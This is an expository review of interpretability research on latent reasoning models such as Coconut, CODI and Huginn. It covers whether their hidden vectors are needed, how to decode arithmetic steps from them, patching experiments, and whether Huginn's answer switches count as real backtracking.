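A model that writes "5 + 8 = 13" before giving a verdict leaves a record of its steps that anyone can read, though the record may be unreliable. *Latent reasoning models* carry out their intermediate steps in hidden vectors and write only the answer, so researchers can study those steps only through the activations.

### Feeding a vector back

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, had a model take its intermediate steps without choosing tokens. Their method, Coconut, feeds the final layer's vector straight back in:

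ordinary model: next input = vector of the chosen token

Coconut: next input = final-layer vector at the current position

After a fixed number of these steps, a special marker switches the model back to writing words. Hao and colleagues mainly used GPT-2 Small, whose vectors have 768 numbers, whereas a written token would pass on only the model's choice from about 50,000 vocabulary entries. Unlike the filler dots that Pfau and colleagues tested, the vector also carries results from the last layer back to the first.

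Training starts from written solutions, such as one with the steps 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The first stage replaces the first step with one or two vectors, and the model learns to write the rest. Later stages replace more steps until only the answer is left in words. A vector doesn't have to match the step it replaces, as long as it helps the model predict what follows. *CODI* (2025) describes another design, in which one model learns to solve problems both in words and in vectors. Training also pulls the model's activation at a key token when it reasons in vectors toward its value when it reasons in words.

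Coconut scored 97.0% on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about made-up categories, such as "Every bompus is a wumpus." A model that wrote its steps scored 77.5%. On school mathematics, Coconut did worse than the model that wrote its steps, scoring 34.1% compared with 42.9%. Hao and colleagues suggested that a vector can hold several possible next steps at once, which would let the model explore many branches of a puzzle in parallel. Their evidence came from making the model switch to words early. In one puzzle, the most likely next category after one vector had a probability of 0.33, but after two vectors a different branch had a probability of 0.87.

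### The same answers without the vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested whether the models need these vectors at all. They studied Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) and Llama-3.2-1B on three datasets: ProsQA, a similar logic set called PrOntoQA, and GSM8k-Aug, which contains school mathematics problems. Each model normally used six vectors. The researchers ended the latent phase early, after zero to five vectors, and recorded when the answer stopped changing. They did the same with models that wrote their steps. The ranges cover the two base models:

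| Dataset | Share of written steps needed | Share of Coconut vectors needed | Share of CODI vectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k-Aug | 91–99% | 23–69% | 38–54% |
| ProsQA | 75–98% | 0% | 1–4% |
| PrOntoQA | 47–55% | about 0% | under 1% |

On the logic puzzles, the latent models almost always gave the same answer with or without their vectors. Replacing each vector with an average over other problems changed their accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. On GSM8k-Aug, the same replacement lowered it by 5.8 to 31.5 points.

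Coconut's advantage on logic therefore probably came from its training. To check this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer directly, in words or through vectors. On both logic sets, Coconut did equally well with and without vectors, and CODI's scores with and without them differed by at most 0.4 points. On arithmetic, vectors beat direct answers by at most 5.9 points, and in two of the four models they did slightly worse. A model trained only to use vectors can come to depend on them even if they barely improve its scores.

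PrOntoQA also has a shortcut. A typical puzzle says that Max is a vumpus and a lorpus, and the solver must find which one leads to the property in question. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that the correct category is always the one with more categories below it, which is also the one that appears more often in the puzzle. A model could solve every puzzle by counting words, though they did not show that their models do this.

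Two findings undermine the claim that Coconut searches in parallel. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that the leading candidate after the first vector was usually already the model's final answer. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a control model with a fixed set of learned tokens in place of the vectors, so it could not feed anything back. The control model showed the same search-like pattern. Parallel search may still be possible in other models. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, who found it in models that learned latent reasoning from scratch but not in models that had first learned to write ordinary text.

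### Decoding arithmetic steps

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to decode the vectors on arithmetic problems, where the vectors matter. They used the logit lens, which converts a vector into scores for vocabulary tokens, and kept the ten highest-scoring tokens for each vector. In one problem, Carmen spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudokus. The top ten tokens at successive positions included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the results of the three steps in a normal solution.

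A program that searched for known solutions in this way found a complete one for 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model, and for 24% to 36% of wrong ones. When the researchers searched for five solutions to unrelated problems instead, the best match appeared only 2% to 8% of the time. Longer solutions were harder to find. For Coconut on GPT-2 Small, the rate among correct answers fell from 99% for two-step problems to 38% for five-step problems.

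Their second method does not need a known solution. For each vector, it takes the highest-scoring whole number and lists the calculations that could have produced it. In one problem, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals. One vector decoded as 17, which could be 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. The researchers then changed the 5 in the question to 6, so that the first calculation gives 16 and the second gives 18. The vector decoded as 16, which supports the first. The method runs three tests like this on each candidate step and links the steps that pass into a full solution.

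On 460 suitable problems, this produced a verified solution for 93% of Coconut's correct answers on GPT-2 Small if each step had to pass one test, 84% if it had to pass two, and 67% if it had to pass all three. The rates for wrong answers were up to 62 points lower. But moving Coconut to the larger Llama model lowered the rate by up to 49 points, to less than half.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that a readable solution is a sign of a correct answer, and that models may go wrong when they skip steps. But their method checks only for correct arithmetic. If a model adds 9 and 20 and gets 30, the program can't match that step, so most answers that are wrong because of an arithmetic slip will lack a verified solution. Difficulty may also help explain the link between readable solutions and correct answers, since long problems are harder to decode and probably harder to solve.

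Because these tests change the question rather than the vector itself, they show that a vector's content follows the numbers in the question, but not that the model uses that content. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe this evidence as correlational. Aswal and colleagues trained a control model that shows why the distinction matters. Intermediate results could be decoded from its hidden states more often than from CODI's, yet it solved 26.4% of the arithmetic problems, while CODI solved 41.8%.

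### Swapping a stored value

A patching study from December 2025 provides the missing causal evidence for CODI on Llama-3.2-1B. Each problem had three steps. For example, a team has 3 members, 5 more join, and each member then recruits 2 people. The intermediate results are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, the model stored the intermediate results in its third and fifth vectors.

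The researchers replaced these vectors with averages from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same when those problems had the same intermediate values and fell when they didn't. The researchers then tested whether the answer changed as the arithmetic predicts. In the team example, replacing the stored 16 with 20 should change the answer to 8 + 20 = 28. The model gave the predicted answer far more often than it did with the original vector or a random one, so the replacement did more than disrupt the model's computation.

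The swap still failed in many cases because the question still pointed to the original answer, and the model can work out part of the solution from the question alone. The researchers then removed the specific numbers from the model's activations on the question, which left it almost unable to answer. Restoring the vectors brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate values worked just as well, so the vectors' effect came mostly from the numbers stored in them.

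This is good evidence that the model calculates in steps, at least on short problems of a fixed form, but it doesn't reveal the whole algorithm. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own experiments, where swapping full vectors shows that a vector is sufficient to carry a value in a particular setting but not that the value has only one encoding. The model may also handle longer problems differently. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite a study by Liang and Pan in which CODI stored the intermediate values of short chains but not the middle values of longer ones.

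### Changing answers midway

Some latent models add depth instead of extra positions. Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights, has two opening layers, a block of four layers that it can repeat many times, and two closing layers. Its developers varied the number of repeats during training, so the closing layers can turn the state after any repeat into an answer. This gives researchers a more trustworthy readout than the logit lens usually does.

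Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, used it to follow Huginn through 30 repeats on 260 multiple-choice questions, each with its four options in 25 different orders. One question said that starfish are not fish and asked how to classify them. Huginn first favored "fish" and later switched to "echinoderm". They counted a case as backtracking if one answer led for at least three repeats in a row and another then led for at least three and was the final answer.

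This happened in 32% of cases, and those cases were 34% more accurate than the rest. The abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar to the question in 72% of switches, the second most similar in 22% and the least similar in 6%. These shares add up to 100%, so the abandoned answer was never the correct one, and the chance rate is one in three rather than the 25% that Cui and Ye use for four options. The 72% is still more than double the corrected rate.

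The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because only 52% of switches ended on the correct answer. If "34%" means a relative increase, Huginn was right in about 39% of the other cases. If it means percentage points, the figure would be 18%, which is worse than guessing.

Cui and Ye conclude that Huginn can "be wrong, notice, and recover." It needed 54% more repeats to settle with the original wrong options than when they substituted obviously unrelated ones. When they removed the correct option, it never settled.

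All of this could happen without the model detecting anything. Psychologists have had a similar debate about people who reverse a decision. *Changing our minds about changes of mind* (Fleming, 2016) describes one theory that people keep weighing evidence after they choose, and another that the brain has additional mechanisms for detecting errors. Fleming thinks both may be right.

A simple example shows how accumulation alone could produce Huginn's switches. Suppose "fish" gets a score of 2 immediately because it resembles the question, and then gains nothing. "Echinoderm" starts at 0 and gains 0.6 with each repeat:

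| Repeat | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Echinoderm | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

"Fish" leads for three repeats and "echinoderm" for the next three, so the switch counts as backtracking, although no part of the process detects an error. The example also explains why the abandoned answer usually resembles the question and why unrelated wrong options shorten the process. If slower evidence is more reliable, the example explains the higher accuracy too.

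Other work on Huginn gives the simpler account some support. Huginn receives the question again at every repeat, and Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found that it keeps information available by continually recomputing it from the question rather than storing it. Huginn may therefore settle on an answer gradually as it reprocesses the question, without keeping running totals as in the example. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for stepwise calculation in Huginn on problems such as 2 × 3 + 1. The intermediate result, 6, and the final answer, 7, became more likely together in the early repeats, rather than 6 emerging first. The two swapped ranks around the sixth repeat, which Lu and colleagues say might reflect some re-evaluation.

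A sudden switch would not settle the matter either. *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (Lam-Muir, 2026) found that in a much smaller looped model, the correct answer typically took the lead in one large jump, even though the model was reaching an answer for the first time and had no earlier choice to correct.

Cui and Ye varied the answer options but never changed the hidden states. Doing so could separate the two accounts. For the same question, Huginn may switch answers under some orders of the options and not under others. A researcher could pair a run that switches with one that doesn't, choosing runs in which the wrong answer has the same lead, and compare their activations just before the switch. Averaging the differences over many questions should cancel out the content of particular answers. The researcher would then remove the resulting direction at every repeat,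 because Wang and Reid found that a single edit to Huginn loses its effect after about two repeats.

If Huginn has a separate error detector, removing this direction should prevent switches without slowing the model's first choices on easy questions. If a single accumulation process produces both first choices and switches, removing the direction should slow both. Removing a random direction of similar influence should have neither effect. A mixed result would fit Fleming's suggestion that an error signal can trigger further weighing of evidence.

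### What carries over to ordinary models

Ordinary models also hold intermediate results that they never write, as when Claude Haiku 3.5 used Texas as a step between Dallas and Austin. Wang and Reid found another example in Qwen3.6-27B, a standard transformer. Its middle layers represented Italy when it was given "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", which doesn't name the country. The work on CODI shows that researchers can sometimes read such a result, replace it and predict the new answer.

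Interpreting the vectors may be easier in CODI than in other models. Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that this may be why their vectors are readable. A model that learned to reason in vectors only from rewards for correct answers might represent its steps in a less familiar way. CODI also keeps each value at a known position, whereas an ordinary model can spread a result over many layers and tokens. The models studied are also tiny, since GPT-2 Small has about a thousandth as many weights as gpt-oss-120b, and even the larger models in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) have only 4 billion.

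Models that had learned to write out steps for the same logic puzzles needed about half of those steps or more, so the logic results don't imply that ordinary models could skip theirs. Huginn also does much better when it writes out its steps. Lu and colleagues found that it then solved 25% to 38% of school mathematics problems, depending on how strictly they scored the format, but under 5% when it had to answer at once, even with 256 repeats.

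None of these experiments gave a model a proposed answer to check. CODI would be convenient for this test because researchers already know where it stores its intermediate values. They could train it to judge answers as well as produce them, then show it the team problem with the wrong answer 28. If CODI normally rejects 28 but accepts it when they change the stored 16 to 20, its judgment depends on a value it computed without writing it out.
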